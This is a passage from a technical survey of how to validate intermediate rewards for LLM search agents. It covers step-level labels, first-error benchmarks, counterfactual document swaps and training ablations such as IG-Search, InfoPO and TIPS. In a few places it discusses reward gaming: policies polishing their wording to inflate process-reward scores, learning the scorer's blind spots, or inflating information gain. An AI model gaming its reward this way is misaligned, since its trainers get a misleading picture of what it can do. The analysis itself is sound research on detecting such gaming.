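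The comparison should also cover several checkpoints, because the policy and its mistakes change during training. When the policy scores its own trajectories, the researcher can separate changes in behavior from changes in scoring by having an early and a late checkpoint each score the trajectories from both. If the AUROC rises only with the later scorer, the model has become better at recognizing useful evidence. If it rises with the later trajectories under either scorer, the increase comes from changes in the agent's behavior.

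## Checking the signal against independent labels of steps

Telling sound reasoning from a lucky guess requires labels for individual steps that don't depend on the signal being tested. If an intermediate reward is high on steps that people mark as good and low on steps they mark as bad, in both successful and failed attempts, this is better evidence that the reward gives credit to the right steps than a comparison of whole trajectories would be. Most step labels are for mathematics, where it is clearest what counts as a wrong step, but some now exist for agent tasks.

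### Why the outcome is a poor label for a step

The easiest way to label steps is to give each one the outcome of the whole solution. But if the first error in a failed ten-step solution is equally likely to occur at any step, an average of 4.5 steps come before it, so at least 45% of the steps labeled incorrect are actually correct. Successful solutions can also contain errors that the model later corrected or that did not affect the answer.

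Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) assume in *The Weakest Link Tells It All* that a solution is correct only if every step is. A wrong answer then implies that some step is wrong but doesn't identify which one. They first tried to find the wrong step from outcomes alone. They trained a scorer to give each step an error score, so that the highest score in a solution predicted whether the solution failed. The scorer soon gave meaningful scores only at the last step, where it had the whole solution as input and could predict the outcome without locating the error. They then replaced the maximum with a weighted average in which every step keeps some weight.

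In *Linking Process to Outcome*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025) measured how much it helps to train a process reward model on the position of the first error as well as on outcomes. They used the model to pick the best of 128 solutions to each problem in MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. Without error positions, its picks were right 38.2% of the time, compared with 44.8% for taking the most common answer. Its accuracy rose to 47.6% with 10% of the positions and 56.6% with all of them.

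### How researchers label steps

PRM800K, a widely used set of mathematical solutions, has human labels for each step. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) provides such labels for agents that use tools, and adds a neutral label for exploratory actions that contribute nothing. The search for films about clowns in the Killer Clown example would probably be labeled neutral.

Many labelers mark only the first error. Suppose step 3 of a solution gives a price as $40 instead of $50, and step 4 adds $10 to get $50. The addition is right but the total is wrong, so step 4 could be labeled either way. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, stop at the first error because of this ambiguity. Jia and colleagues get the same information by labeling partial solutions instead of steps. A partial solution is wrong if it contains any error, so every longer version is wrong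 too.

Another approach is to sample continuations from each step and label the step by how often they succeed. Jia and colleagues object that this measures what the model does next rather than whether the step is correct. A capable model may repair an arithmetic slip, so the slip gets a good label, while a correct first step on a hard problem gets a bad label. The label also depends on which model is sampled. If a weak model succeeds from a step 10% of the time and a strong one 80% of the time, a 50% cutoff gives that step opposite labels. This dependence is partly an advantage for training, because the credit a turn deserves also depends on the policy.

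For tool calls, a program can compare actions with a reference. *ToolPRMBench* (2026) starts from a correct history, has a model propose the next action, and checks the tool name and key arguments against the known correct action. It discards actions that match and keeps those that differ as errors. This isolates single mistakes but cannot show how one mistake leads to another, so the benchmark also includes complete failed attempts in which a language model marks the faulty step. Exact comparison would be too strict for search queries, since many different queries can find the same article.

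### Finding the first error

The standard test in mathematics is *ProcessBench* (2024). The scorer receives a problem and a step-by-step solution, and must either identify the earliest wrong step or conclude that there is none. The main result is the harmonic mean of two accuracies:

F1 = 2 × (accuracy on flawed solutions × accuracy on correct solutions) / (sum of the two accuracies)

A scorer that never reports an error therefore gets an F1 of 0, and one that reports errors everywhere gets close to 0. *FreePRM* (2025) reports that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct found the first error in 44.4% of flawed grade-school solutions but accepted only 6.2% of the correct ones. The ordinary average of the two rates is 25.3, but the F1, which is their harmonic mean, is 10.9.

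The F1 can be low even when a scorer judges most steps correctly, because one false alarm makes its result for the whole solution wrong. Suppose a scorer judges each step correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others. It accepts all ten steps of a correct solution 60% of the time. When a flawed solution has its first error at step 5, the scorer identifies that step as the first error 77% of the time. Its F1 is then about 68.

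| Scorer | Average score over four problem sets |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, prompted | 5 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, prompted | 11 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, scoring from its probabilities | 37 |
| The same model after unsupervised training (Gadetsky and colleagues) | 48 |
| RefCritic-Qwen | 68 |
| RefCritic-R1 | 77 |

uPRM, the unsupervised model of Gadetsky and colleagues, learns from the probabilities that a language model gives to "correct" and "incorrect" marks after each step. Its F1 is 58.3 on grade-school problems and 39.8 on the hardest of the four sets. The critics in *RefCritic* (2025) also learned without step labels. They write a critique before giving a verdict, and their average output grew during training to 3,500 tokens for one model and 8,000 for the other. Generating this much text takes far more computation than an information-gain reward. These models are also well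 behind the best current ones, so 77 is not an upper limit.

The F1 of a process reward model also depends on the cutoff below which a step counts as wrong. *FreePRM* found that F1 rose as the cutoff increased, peaked at 0.9, and then fell sharply. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) chose each model's cutoff using only the grade-school problems, which makes the results on the other sets a fairer test. In one of its scoring methods, the cutoff applies to the change in score since the previous step. Researchers could test an information-gain reward the same way, by flagging the first step at which the gold answer's probability falls by more than a set amount.

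*PRMBench* (2025) covers particular types of error, with 83,456 step labels on 6,216 solutions. Process reward models detected only some of these errors. The benchmark's solutions come from PRM800K, so *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) excludes models trained on that data from the comparison. The two benchmarks also compute their final scores differently, so their scores are not directly comparable.

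*AgentProcessBench* found that language models judging agents' tool use were biased toward calling steps correct, the opposite of the Llama models' mistake in mathematics. It also found that weaker agents can have a higher share of correct steps because they stop early. For example, an agent that takes two correct steps and one wrong one before giving up scores 67%, while an agent that takes five correct steps and then makes an error that spoils the next four scores 50%, despite getting further. The benchmark therefore also measures how accurately the judges identify the first error.

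In AgentProcessBench, language models that judged outcomes well also tended to judge steps well. This gives some support to choosing a judge by how well it separates correct from incorrect trajectories. But the correlation is across these models, and it might not hold for a reward computed from the policy's own probabilities.

### Scores that stay high after an error

Zhang, Shan and colleagues plotted the scores of several reward models at each step of two flawed solutions. An outcome reward model, trained to judge finished solutions, gave volatile scores that had little to do with which steps were correct. PQM, a process reward model that learns to rank the steps within a solution, could give high scores after a fatal error. Their own model's score stayed high until the error, then dropped and remained low.

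A score that stays high after an error does the most harm when training rewards the score's level, but training that rewards changes in the score still doesn't penalize the error.

The low scores after the error result partly from how the model of Zhang, Shan and colleagues computes them. The model estimates h, the probability that a step makes the correct answer unreachable, given that no earlier step has done so. The score is the product of (1 − h) over all steps so far. If h is 0.02, 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05 over four steps, the score is 0.98 after the first step, 0.93 after the second, and about 0.09 after the third and fourth. Because no factor exceeds 1, the score can never rise. If the model wrongly assigns a high h to an error that can be repaired, the score stays low even if a later step repairs it.

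Two plots are also too few to estimate how often PQM makes this mistake. The solutions come from Math-Shepherd, a dataset whose step labels are estimated from sampled continuations, so the marked error may not be where the reasoning first went wrong.

### Tool calls labeled after the fact

Kong and colleagues checked InfoPO's reward against labels for individual actions. They used τ²-Bench, a benchmark in which an agent provides simulated customer service for an airline, a shop or a telephone company over as many as 50 turns. Their labels, which played no part in training, follow written rules:

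- A *good* action is a tool call that runs and is neither misused nor repeated, or a message with some content that is not a repeat.
- A *meaningless* action is an invalid, misused or repeated call, an empty or repeated message, or an early end to the task.
- An *informative failure* is a sensible call that fails but reveals something, such as a lookup showing that an order is not in the database.

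InfoPO rewards a turn for how its feedback affects the next action, so Kong and colleagues grouped the rewards by both the rewarded action and the action that followed.

| Grouping | Good | Meaningless |
|---|---|---|
| Action that earned the reward, mean | 0.380 | 0.017 |
| Action that earned the reward, median | 0.247 | 0.012 |
| Next action, mean | 0.275 | 0.098 |
| Next action, tool calls only, mean | 0.553 | 0.110 |

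In the first row, which matters most for training, good actions received about 22 times as much reward as meaningless ones. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰⁸), but an AUROC is needed to show how well the reward separates the two classes.

Some of the difference follows from the definitions. When an agent repeats a lookup, the result is already in the history, so hiding the second copy barely changes what the agent does next. The reward is correctly close to zero, but the repetition accounts for both the low reward and the "meaningless" label.

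The standard for a good action is also low. Looking up the wrong flight could count as good if the call ran and was not a repeat. The check shows that the reward separates working actions from broken or redundant ones, which is much easier than separating a helpful question from a useless one. The rewards before good tool calls may be large simply because a valid call often copies a booking code from the feedback, and the agent could hardly have produced that code without seeing it. Copying the wrong customer's code would also earn a large reward.

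Informative failures would be the most interesting class, because a right-or-wrong label doesn't capture their value, but Kong and colleagues report averages only for the other two classes. InfoPO may well undervalue informative failures. A lookup that returns "order not found" reads almost the same as InfoPO's placeholder, "No information found." Replacing one with the other may hardly affect the next action, even if the agent needed to know that the lookup had failed.

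### Documents that contain the answer

IG-Search retrieved a document containing the gold answer in a larger share of its searches than Search-R1 or AutoRefine, which has the same trajectory-level rewards but no information gain. This is independent evidence that training improved the searches.

However, it comes from comparing whole training runs. A direct test of the signal would be to check whether, within one run, searches that found the answer had higher gains than those that missed it.

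The share also depends on how many searches the agent makes. On questions that need one fact, the fully trained IG-Search agent averaged 1.3 searches and the AutoRefine agent 2.0. Suppose that under both methods, first searches find the answer 60% of the time and second searches 40% of the time. An agent that always searches twice then has a share of 50%, while one that makes a second search in only 30% of its attempts has a share of 55%, although its queries are no better. Comparing only first searches would remove this effect. The effect should be smaller on questions that need several facts, where the two agents averaged 2.4 and 2.3 searches.

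Checking whether a document contains the answer does not always show whether the document is useful. To name the father of the father of experimental psychology, an agent must first identify Wilhelm Wundt, but a page that names Wundt and not his father would not count as useful. For the question about the director of *Forrest Gump*, any page that mentions Robert Zemeckis would count, even one about a different film.

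### Gains that fall from one search to the next

*IG-Search* also examines the average gain by position. All values here are in nats per answer token.

| Setting | First search | Second search | Third search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 0.45 | Near 0 | Lower than the second |
| End of training | 0.92 | 0.32 | Lower than the second |
| Final test, one-fact questions | 1.18 | 0.24 | Not reported |
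| Final test, multi-fact questions | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.31 |

The argument is that a signal measuring real information should behave this way, because the first search starts with no evidence and later searches add to what the agent has already found. The order held from the first iteration, so training did not create it.

But a signal can show this pattern without tracking query quality. For example, a reward of 1 for the first search, 1/2 for the second and 1/3 for the third would fall with each search, whatever the agent searched for.

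Gains can also fall from one search to the next when the queries are equally good. Suppose each search has a 60% chance of finding the right article. Finding it raises the probability of the gold answer from 0.10 to 0.60, and finding it again changes nothing. The first search has an average gain of 0.6 × log 6 = 1.08. The second can help only if the first missed, so its average is 0.43, and the third's is 0.17. The signal correctly measures what each search added, but it gives equally good queries very different rewards depending on when the agent wrote them.

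The later averages may also come from harder questions, because an agent tends to search a third time only when two searches have not been enough. Suppose half the questions take one search with a gain of 1.5, and the other half take three searches with a gain of 0.3 each. The average gain is then 0.90 for the first search and 0.30 for the second and third, even though the gain does not fall from one search to the next on any individual question.

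Comparing question types gives better evidence. From the first search to the second, the average gain falls by 80% on questions that need one fact but by only 25% on questions that need several. A signal that depended only on a search's position could not produce this difference. The difference suggests that the gain depends on whether there is still something to find, though the choice of when to search again could explain some of it.

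*IG-Search* also argues that the policy was not gaming the reward, because the gap between positions persisted during training, whereas gaming would have inflated the gain at every position and made the curves converge. But such inflation need not make the curves converge. Adding the same amount at every position leaves the gap unchanged, and multiplying every gain by the same factor widens it.

HotpotQA's labels for supporting sentences would allow a more direct test of query quality. A researcher could compare pairs of searches made at the same position on the same question, and count how often the search that found more supporting sentences had the higher gain.

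### Where the labels fall short

Researchers disagree on what makes a step correct. Jia and colleagues count a step as wrong if its conclusion is false or does not follow from what came before. Zhang, Shan and colleagues say a solution goes wrong when it can no longer reach the correct answer. A mistake that the model later corrects is an error under the first definition but not the second. Agents often correct themselves, but Jia and colleagues leave self-correction out of their main analysis.

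Labels made by language models, like some of those in PRMBench and ToolPRMBench, can favor scorers that make the same mistakes as the labeler. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a perfect scorer will match 90% of them, while a scorer that makes exactly the labeler's mistakes will match them all. Human filtering, which PRMBench uses, reduces this problem to the extent that people catch the mistakes.

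Labels also become less representative as models change. The solutions in ProcessBench come from models available in 2024. A policy in training now will make different mistakes, and may even learn to make the ones the scorer misses. Rules such as those of Kong and colleagues have an advantage because a program can apply them to new trajectories from every checkpoint with little compute.

A scorer's agreement with step labels may not predict how useful it is, even if the labels are accurate. Gadetsky and colleagues used ten process reward models to pick the best of eight solutions on three mathematics benchmarks. With each model, the chosen solutions had an average accuracy between 60.0% and 60.8%, although at least one of the eight solutions was right 69.1% of the time. Their unsupervised model reached 60.1%, and a version trained on human step labels reached 60.0%. They conclude that a reward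 model's accuracy does not fully predict how useful it is.

A wrong step can still be useful. An agent might write that the Killer Clown was Ted Bundy, search for Bundy's crimes, and find that they don't match the question. A first-error label would mark the false claim, and a label for partial solutions would also mark every later step as wrong. But the search ruled out Bundy and may have led the agent to John Wayne Gacy, the actual Killer Clown. An intermediate reward that agreed perfectly with these labels would discourage the agent from checking its own guesses.

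## Changing the evidence or the reader and watching the signal respond

Step labels can show whether a signal is high on good steps, but not what makes it high. A more direct test is to replace one part of a trajectory, keep the rest fixed, and compute the signal again. Researchers call the altered trajectory a *counterfactual context*. If an information-gain reward measures how useful the retrieved documents are, replacing them with unrelated documents should lower it, and rewording the agent's notes should hardly change it.

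### What a replacement can establish

In the Killer Clown example, the model gives the gold answer a probability of 0.60 with the article on Gacy in the transcript and 0.12 with documents from other questions. The question, earlier turns and query are the same in both transcripts, and the model only scores a fixed answer, so random variation in its writing cannot explain the difference. The article must therefore have raised the model's confidence relative to the other documents. A gap between correct and incorrect trajectories does not support such a firm conclusion, because the trajectories may differ in many ways.

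This conclusion is about the model's confidence, not whether the agent will succeed. To find out whether the article led to the right answer, a researcher would have to let the agent continue from both transcripts. With unrelated documents, the agent might search again and find the article. If 70% of continuations succeeded with unrelated documents and 75% with the article, the search would have added only 5 percentage points to the success rate, despite its gain of 1.61.

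The result also depends on whether the documents are swapped or deleted. Swapping in documents from another question creates a transcript that the agent would rarely encounter in practice, and deleting the documents makes the transcript shorter as well as less informative.

### Four replacements for the same documents

*IG-Search* compares four counterfactual contexts by training a 3-billion-parameter model with each. It measures accuracy as the share of answers that exactly match the gold answer, averaged over seven question sets.

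| What replaces the real documents | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| Documents and summary from another question (default) | 0.430 |
| Documents from another question, with the agent's own summary kept | 0.428 |
| Lowest-ranked documents for the same query | 0.414 |
| Nothing, with the summary also removed | 0.403 |

Training without the information-gain reward also gave 0.403, so an empty context removed the reward's whole benefit. Three runs of the default version with different random seeds had a standard deviation of 0.005. If the other versions vary as much, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.007. The 0.002 difference between the two versions with random documents is well within this, while the 0.027 difference between the default and the empty context is almost four times 0.007.

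The lowest-ranked documents probably made a worse comparison because they were still related to the question. A good query can return useful pages even far down the list. For example, if lower-ranked pages about Gacy's trial give the gold answer a probability of 0.45, the gain is log(0.60/0.45) = 0.29 instead of 1.61. Because 0.29 is below the cutoff of 0.5, an excellent query receives no reward.

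*IG-Search* attributes the failure of the empty-context comparison to length. Adding three documents to a transcript may change a model's probabilities whatever the documents contain, and the comparison does not separate this effect from the value of the information. *IG-Search* notes that accuracy suffered most on questions that need several facts, where the bias could accumulate over several searches. But removing the reward also does the most damage on those questions, so the same pattern would appear whatever had made the reward useless. The difference in length also does not grow from one search to the next, because each measurement removes the documents from only one search and leaves the earlier ones in place.

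Keeping the agent's summary made very little difference, which is harder to explain. If the summary names the answer, the model can still copy it after the documents are removed, so the gain should shrink for the searches that worked best. Perhaps many summaries leave out the answer, or perhaps training tolerates large errors in the signal. Accuracy after training cannot distinguish between these explanations, but measuring the gains of the same searches under all four contexts would.

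### Placeholders that give similar signals

Kong and colleagues also tried four replacements for the feedback in InfoPO, but compared the signal instead of accuracy after training. The mean signal was 0.207 with the default placeholder, "No information found.", 0.193 with "Empty observation.", 0.220 with random tokens, and 0.205 with a padding token repeated to the average length of the feedback. None of the differences from the default was statistically significant.

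This seems to conflict with the IG-Search result, where using an empty context eliminated the reward's whole benefit. Part of the explanation may be that each of InfoPO's placeholders leaves some text where the feedback was, while the empty context in IG-Search leaves none. Length alone seems to matter little in InfoPO, since the two short texts gave about the same mean as the padding of average length. It could matter more in IG-Search, where the missing text is three retrieved documents and a summary.

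How each method uses the gain probably matters too. InfoPO subtracts the group's mean gain, so a shift that affects every turn equally cancels out. IG-Search adds the gain to the advantage without subtracting a mean. Suppose two searches have gains of 0.2 and 1.2, and a different comparison context adds 0.4 to both. If InfoPO normalized these two gains as a group, they would be −1 and 1 both before and after the shift. In IG-Search, a gain of 0.2 is below the cutoff and earns nothing, but the shift raises it to 0.6, which is above the cutoff, so the agent would earn a reward for a nearly useless search.

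Similar means also do not guarantee that each turn gets a similar reward under different placeholders. If one placeholder gave two turns signals of 0.4 and 0, and another gave them 0 and 0.4, the means would be identical but training would favor opposite turns. Kong and colleagues show that the distributions of the signal overlap, but this could happen even with overlapping distributions. Correlating the signals of the same turns under different placeholders would show whether it does, and training with each placeholder would show whether the choice affects accuracy.

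### Searches for facts the model already knows

Even with a suitable comparison context, the signal measures how much documents help one particular model, which may already be able to answer without them. *IG-Search* gives three examples, with per-token log-probabilities of the gold answer.

| Question | With retrieved documents | With random documents | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of France? | −0.15 | −0.28 | 0.13 |
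| Who was the father of the father of modern experimental psychology? | −1.82 | −3.54 | 1.72 |
| When was the Eiffel Tower completed? | −0.42 | −0.18 | −0.24 |

All three queries are sensible and retrieved text that contains the right answer. But even with random documents, the model gave high probabilities to the right answers about Paris and the Eiffel Tower, so there was little left to gain. It gave "Paris" a log-probability of −0.28, or a probability of 0.76. A log-probability cannot rise above 0, so even a perfect query could not have gained more than 0.28. For the Eiffel Tower, the limit was 0.18, and the actual gain was negative because the retrieved text also mentioned another year. The negative gain correctly reflects the model's lower confidence, but it doesn't mean the query was bad.

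The *dead zone* in IG-Search sets gains between −0.5 and 0.5 to zero, which removes both of these small gains. Log-probabilities cannot exceed zero, so a search can earn a positive reward only if the model gives the gold answer a probability below about 0.61 with random documents. The dead zone therefore always blocks rewards for looking up facts the model knows well, but it does not always block penalties. If the text about the Eiffel Tower had lowered the probability of "1889" from 0.84 to 0.50, the gain would have been −0.52, and a sensible query would have received a small penalty.

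The dead zone also discards small gains on questions the model cannot answer. For example, a rise in probability from 0.010 to 0.016 is a gain of 0.47 but earns no reward. A filter based on the model's probability with random documents would target known facts more directly. The dead zone still seems to help, since accuracy was 0.416 without it and 0.430 with it.

The Wundt question also shows how the agent's summary can affect the reward for a query. In another version of the example, the agent makes the same query and retrieves the same text, but its summary identifies Wilhelm Wundt and not his father. The gain is then 1.52 instead of 1.72.

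### Evidence that must beat every shortcut

A comparison with random documents shows that the retrieved evidence helps, but not that the model needs all of it. *Dr. Free* (Qian, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the model needs all the evidence by comparing the full set with several partial contexts. The method trains search agents without human-written questions. A proposer model writes the questions, and a solver model learns to answer them by searching. The proposer receives a chain of linked facts with supporting passages and should write a question that requires the whole chain. One such question is which high-speed rail line serves the station at the end of the Ōfunato Line. Answering it should take one passage to identify Ichinoseki Station and another to find that the Tōhoku Shinkansen stops there.

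The proposer's reward is for a whole question instead of a turn, but the calculation is similar to that of an information-gain reward. A frozen model scores the gold answer in each context, and

gain = log p(answer | all passages) − highest log p(answer | any partial context)

The partial contexts are no passages, the starting passage alone, the results of a single search with the question as the query, and each later passage in the chain on its own. Only positive gains earn a reward.

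Two examples show how the gain depends on which contexts the full evidence is compared with. A question built on a link from Lake Ontario to the Saint Lawrence has a gain of 1.42 if the comparison leaves out the starting passage and −0.95 if it includes it, because the starting passage alone supported the answer better than the full evidence did. A question that links *Hypatima* to the Macquarie River has a gain of 9.75 without the single-passage comparisons and −0.12 with them. A gain of 9.75 means that the full evidence made each answer token about 17,000 times as likely, on average, as the best remaining context did, but one of the passages alone made the answer slightly more likely than the full evidence did.

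Subtracting the highest value, rather than an average as IG-Search does with its random documents, exposes a single strong shortcut. Suppose the full evidence gives a log-probability of −0.4, three partial contexts each give −5, and a fourth gives −0.5. Subtracting the average of the four leaves a gain of about 3.5, but subtracting the highest leaves only 0.1.

Qian and colleagues also left out each kind of partial context in turn and trained a 3-billion-parameter solver on the resulting questions.

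| Partial context left out of the comparison | Solver's average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.375 |
| Results of one search | 0.360 |
| No passages at all | 0.330 |
| Individual passages | 0.321 |
| Starting passage | 0.316 |

Three runs with the full set of contexts scored between 0.364 and 0.375. Leaving out the single search may therefore have only a small effect, but the other differences are much larger than the variation between these runs. Leaving the starting passage out of the comparison gave a result close to 0.306, the score with an untrained proposer.

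An empty context was useful in Dr. Free, where it is one of several comparisons and adding it can lower a gain but never raise it. It ruined the reward in IG-Search because it was the only comparison there, so any bias from its length directly affected the reward.

The test does not try pairs of passages, so a question that supposedly needs three could be answerable from two. It also compares probabilities rather than checking whether the evidence is sufficient. If the full evidence gives the answer a probability of 0.90 and one passage gives it 0.80, the gain is still 0.12, although the one passage is probably enough.

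Qian and colleagues therefore had another reader, GPT-4o, answer the questions from each partial context without seeing the gold answer. They used 100 questions each from Dr. Free, Dr. Zero, and a combination of the two. Dr. Zero, an earlier method, rewards the proposer for questions that the solver finds difficult, and the combination adds that reward to Dr. Free's fact chains. The table shows how often GPT-4o found the right answer by each shortcut.

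| Method | No passages | Starting passage | One search | One passage alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. Zero | 17% | 81% | 65% | 88% |
| Fact chains with a difficulty reward | 48% | 20% | 45% | 51% |
| Dr. Free | 5% | 3% | 2% | 5% |

GPT-4o did not compute the reward, so the low rates for Dr. Free are not just a peculiarity of the scoring model. But the check did not include the full evidence, so unanswerable questions could also produce low rates. One of the proposer's questions reads, "Which family of the payload specialist that flew on STS-41-D?" The intended answer is "Walker family", but a reader could fail to give it because the question makes little sense. Reporting how often GPT-4o answers correctly with all of the passages would separate questions that need the full evidence from bad ones.

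### Editing the steps that a reward model scores

The same approach works for process reward models if the steps are edited instead of the documents. Rewording a correct step should leave its score about the same. Changing a price in it from $50 to $40 should lower the score, even if the sentence is still fluent. Moving a step ahead of one it depends on should also lower the score, but swapping two independent steps should not.

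It is most informative to vary correctness and style together. Suppose that a process reward model gives these scores to four versions of one step:

| | Plain wording | Polished wording |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Wrong | 0.40 | 0.80 |

The correct version scores higher with either wording. But polishing the wrong step adds 0.40, while correcting it adds only 0.30, so a policy could increase its reward more by improving its prose than its reasoning. This could be easy to miss in logged solutions, because polished steps may also tend to be correct. *ToolPRMBench* comes close to this kind of test by pairing correct and incorrect tool calls that follow the same history, but it does not vary style separately from correctness.

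### Giving the same replies to a better reader

A useful search may also fail to raise a signal or the success rate because the agent cannot use what it found. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* by keeping the evidence fixed and changing the reader.

One study looked at agents that have to ask questions to solve a task. In one task, the agent works out how much a user cares about different qualities of films by asking which of two films the user prefers, judged on a few of those qualities. A question is informative only if each film is better in some respect, because every user would choose a film that was better on all of them. In a medical task, the agent questions a simulated patient, and the measure of a question is the number of new clinical facts in the reply.

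Zou and colleagues then took fixed sequences of questions and replies and had either the agent or a stronger reader, such as a hand-written rule or a more capable language model, update its beliefs after each reply. In both tasks, the informativeness of the questions correlated much more strongly with the final reward under the stronger reader. Because the questions and replies were the same, the difference came from how well each reader used them. Part of the effect in the film task may be built in, because a good rule for that task gets the most information from the comparisons that count as informative.

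An accurate signal can therefore correlate weakly with success if the agent fails to use good information. Suppose that half of all queries are good and that a signal identifies them perfectly. If the agent reads well, succeeding 80% of the time after a good query and 20% after a bad one, the signal's AUROC is 0.80. If the agent reads badly, succeeding only 30% of the time after a good query and still 20% after a bad one, the same signal's AUROC falls to 0.57.

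The problem also affects the gain when the policy computes it. A policy that cannot understand an article will not become much more confident after retrieving it, so even an excellent query earns little reward. Scoring the same transcript with a stronger model would show whether a low gain comes from the query or from the policy's reading of the article.

Zou and colleagues found that during training on outcome rewards alone, the reward could rise while the agent's questions became no more informative, or even less so. They argue that weakness in either asking good questions or reading the evidence limits improvement in the other. An agent that reads badly gets little reward for asking good questions, and an agent that asks bad questions gets little evidence from which to learn to read. They call this *information self-locking*. Under many assumptions, they prove that when both abilities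 are weak, a small update can improve the agent's questions only in proportion to how well it already reads, and that the current level of both abilities also limits how much its reading can improve.

They also replaced every patient reply with "Unknown" and let the agent continue to its final answer. This tests how the replies affect success, which recomputing a signal does not.

| | Real replies | Every reply "Unknown" | Difference |
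|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 41.25% | 30.50% | 10.75 points |
| After reinforcement learning | 61.00% | 55.50% | 5.50 points |

Training raised accuracy by about 20 points with real replies and by 25 points with no information from the patient, so better use of the replies cannot explain the improvement. The agent also kept more closely to its initial judgment after training. This may be because it could diagnose more cases from the initial description and had less need to ask, rather than because it ignored useful replies. But a reward that measured only the final diagnosis would not have shown that the replies mattered half as much after training.

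Zou and colleagues use the same replacement to label belief updates in their own training method. After an informative reply in the medical task, an update gets a positive label if the agent's beliefs changed at least as much as they would have if the reply had been "Unknown". This discourages the agent from ignoring evidence, but the label depends only on the size of the change, so an agent that becomes convinced of the wrong diagnosis also gets a positive label.

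## Training with and without the signal

The most direct test of whether an intermediate reward helps is to train one model with it and another without it. Information-gain rewards have done well in such tests. But they both provide information about individual turns and make rewards vary more between trajectories, and few experiments separate these two effects.

### Outcome reward, information gain, or both

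Wang and colleagues trained two sizes of the language model Qwen2.5 on outcome rewards alone, on information gain alone, and on both. The table gives the average percentage word overlap with the gold answer on seven question sets. The questions in three of the sets mostly require a single fact, and those in the other four require several.

| Model and reward | One-fact sets | Multi-fact sets | All seven |
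|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, outcome only | 40.5 | 26.2 | 32.3 |
| 3B, gain only | 38.0 | 31.7 | 34.4 |
| 3B, both | 52.4 | 44.0 | 47.6 |
| 7B, outcome only | 55.6 | 49.2 | 51.9 |
| 7B, gain only | 53.2 | 52.6 | 52.8 |
| 7B, both | 59.8 | 57.9 | 58.7 |

Combining the rewards gave the best result on every set at both model sizes. Used alone, the two rewards had similar averages, but information gain did better than outcome on all four multi-fact sets and worse on all three one-fact sets, for both models.

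A signal that identified good searches would produce this pattern, because multi-fact questions depend more on searching well. Added variation could also produce it, because multi-fact questions are harder, so more of their groups contain only failed trajectories, and the model learns nothing from outcome rewards in those groups. The combined reward also helped the smaller model more. Compared with outcome reward alone, it added 15.3 points for the smaller model and 6.8 for the larger one. Wang and colleagues attribute this difference to advantage collapse, which is more severe in the smaller model.

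They also measured how far the entropy of the gold answer fell between the question and the last search. It fell further under IGPO than under outcome-only training, which shows that the optimizer worked but not that the signal is useful. If entropy here means the average negative log-probability of the gold answer, its fall equals the total logarithmic gain. IGPO rewards that gain, so any successful optimization would produce a larger fall. Evidence that the signal is useful has to come from a measure that the reward does not target directly, such as the accuracy of the final answers.

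### TIPS on five models

Xie and colleagues compared TIPS with PPO trained on outcomes alone. The table gives the average percentage of exactly correct answers on the same seven question sets. The PPO figures for the last three models are calculated from the relative improvements they report.

| Model | PPO, outcome only | TIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.2 | 33.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.3 | 41.7 |
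| Qwen2.5-14B | about 40.3 | 45.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | about 45.1 | 48.4 |
| Llama3.1-8B | about 30.1 | 40.3 |

The Llama result is especially useful because Qwen models sometimes improve even when their rewards are meaningless. About 86% of the 7B model's improvement came from three multi-fact sets, HotpotQA (up 8.5 points), 2WikiMultiHopQA (up 10.0) and MuSiQue (up 8.1). None of the other four sets rose by more than 1.5 points.

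Part of the improvement may come from more stable training. The 7B model's accuracy under PPO drifted downward in the middle of training, most of all on multi-fact questions, and only partly recovered. If the reported accuracies were measured at the end of training, the improvement reflects both faster learning and avoiding this decline. Comparing the best checkpoint of each run, chosen on separate validation questions, would show how much each factor contributes.

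The choice of baseline matters even more for GRPO, whose training accuracy collapsed around steps 320–350 in these experiments. With the 7B model, Xie and colleagues report a word overlap of 45.1 for PPO and 35.5 for GRPO. Wang and colleagues, using a different search tool, found almost no difference, with 51.5 for PPO and 51.9 for GRPO. TIPS's improvement over PPO is therefore better evidence of its benefit than its much larger improvement over GRPO.

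Xie and colleagues also tested other turn rewards on the 7B model.

| Turn reward | Trained with GRPO | Trained with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5 | 37.3 |
| Rule-based | 30.4 | 29.5 |
| Language-model judge | 28.2 | Not tested |
| Information gain | Not tested | 40.9 |
| Gain above the previous maximum only | Not tested | 35.2 |

The information-gain figure is slightly below the 41.7 in the main comparison, and Xie and colleagues do not explain the difference. These results can't be used to rank the judge against information gain, because each was tested with a different training algorithm. The rule-based reward, the only one tested with both algorithms, slightly improved performance with GRPO and considerably worsened it with PPO.

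For this model, the rule-based reward depended only on whether a tool call worked. Training often collapsed when the reward also depended on whether the results contained the answer. Giving every working call the same reward provides almost no information about which searches were useful, so the fall from 37.3 to 29.5 shows that frequent rewards are not enough by themselves. But this reward also encourages the agent to search more often, which could be why performance fell.

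### Which model supplies the probabilities

TIPS normally computes the gain with a recent copy of the policy. Xie and colleagues replaced this copy with a different model and kept the other training settings the same.

| Policy | Copy of the policy | Qwen3-4B trained with TIPS | Llama3.1-8B | No turn reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.7 | 30.0 | 29.0 | 37.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 48.4 | 45.9 | 43.0 | About 45.1 |

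The 7B policy did much worse with turn rewards computed from another model's probabilities than with no turn reward. A weak scoring model cannot be the whole explanation, because the TIPS-trained Qwen3-4B answered more questions correctly than the 7B policy did. Xie and colleagues conclude that the scoring model has to resemble the policy. A document that helps one model predict the answer may not help another.

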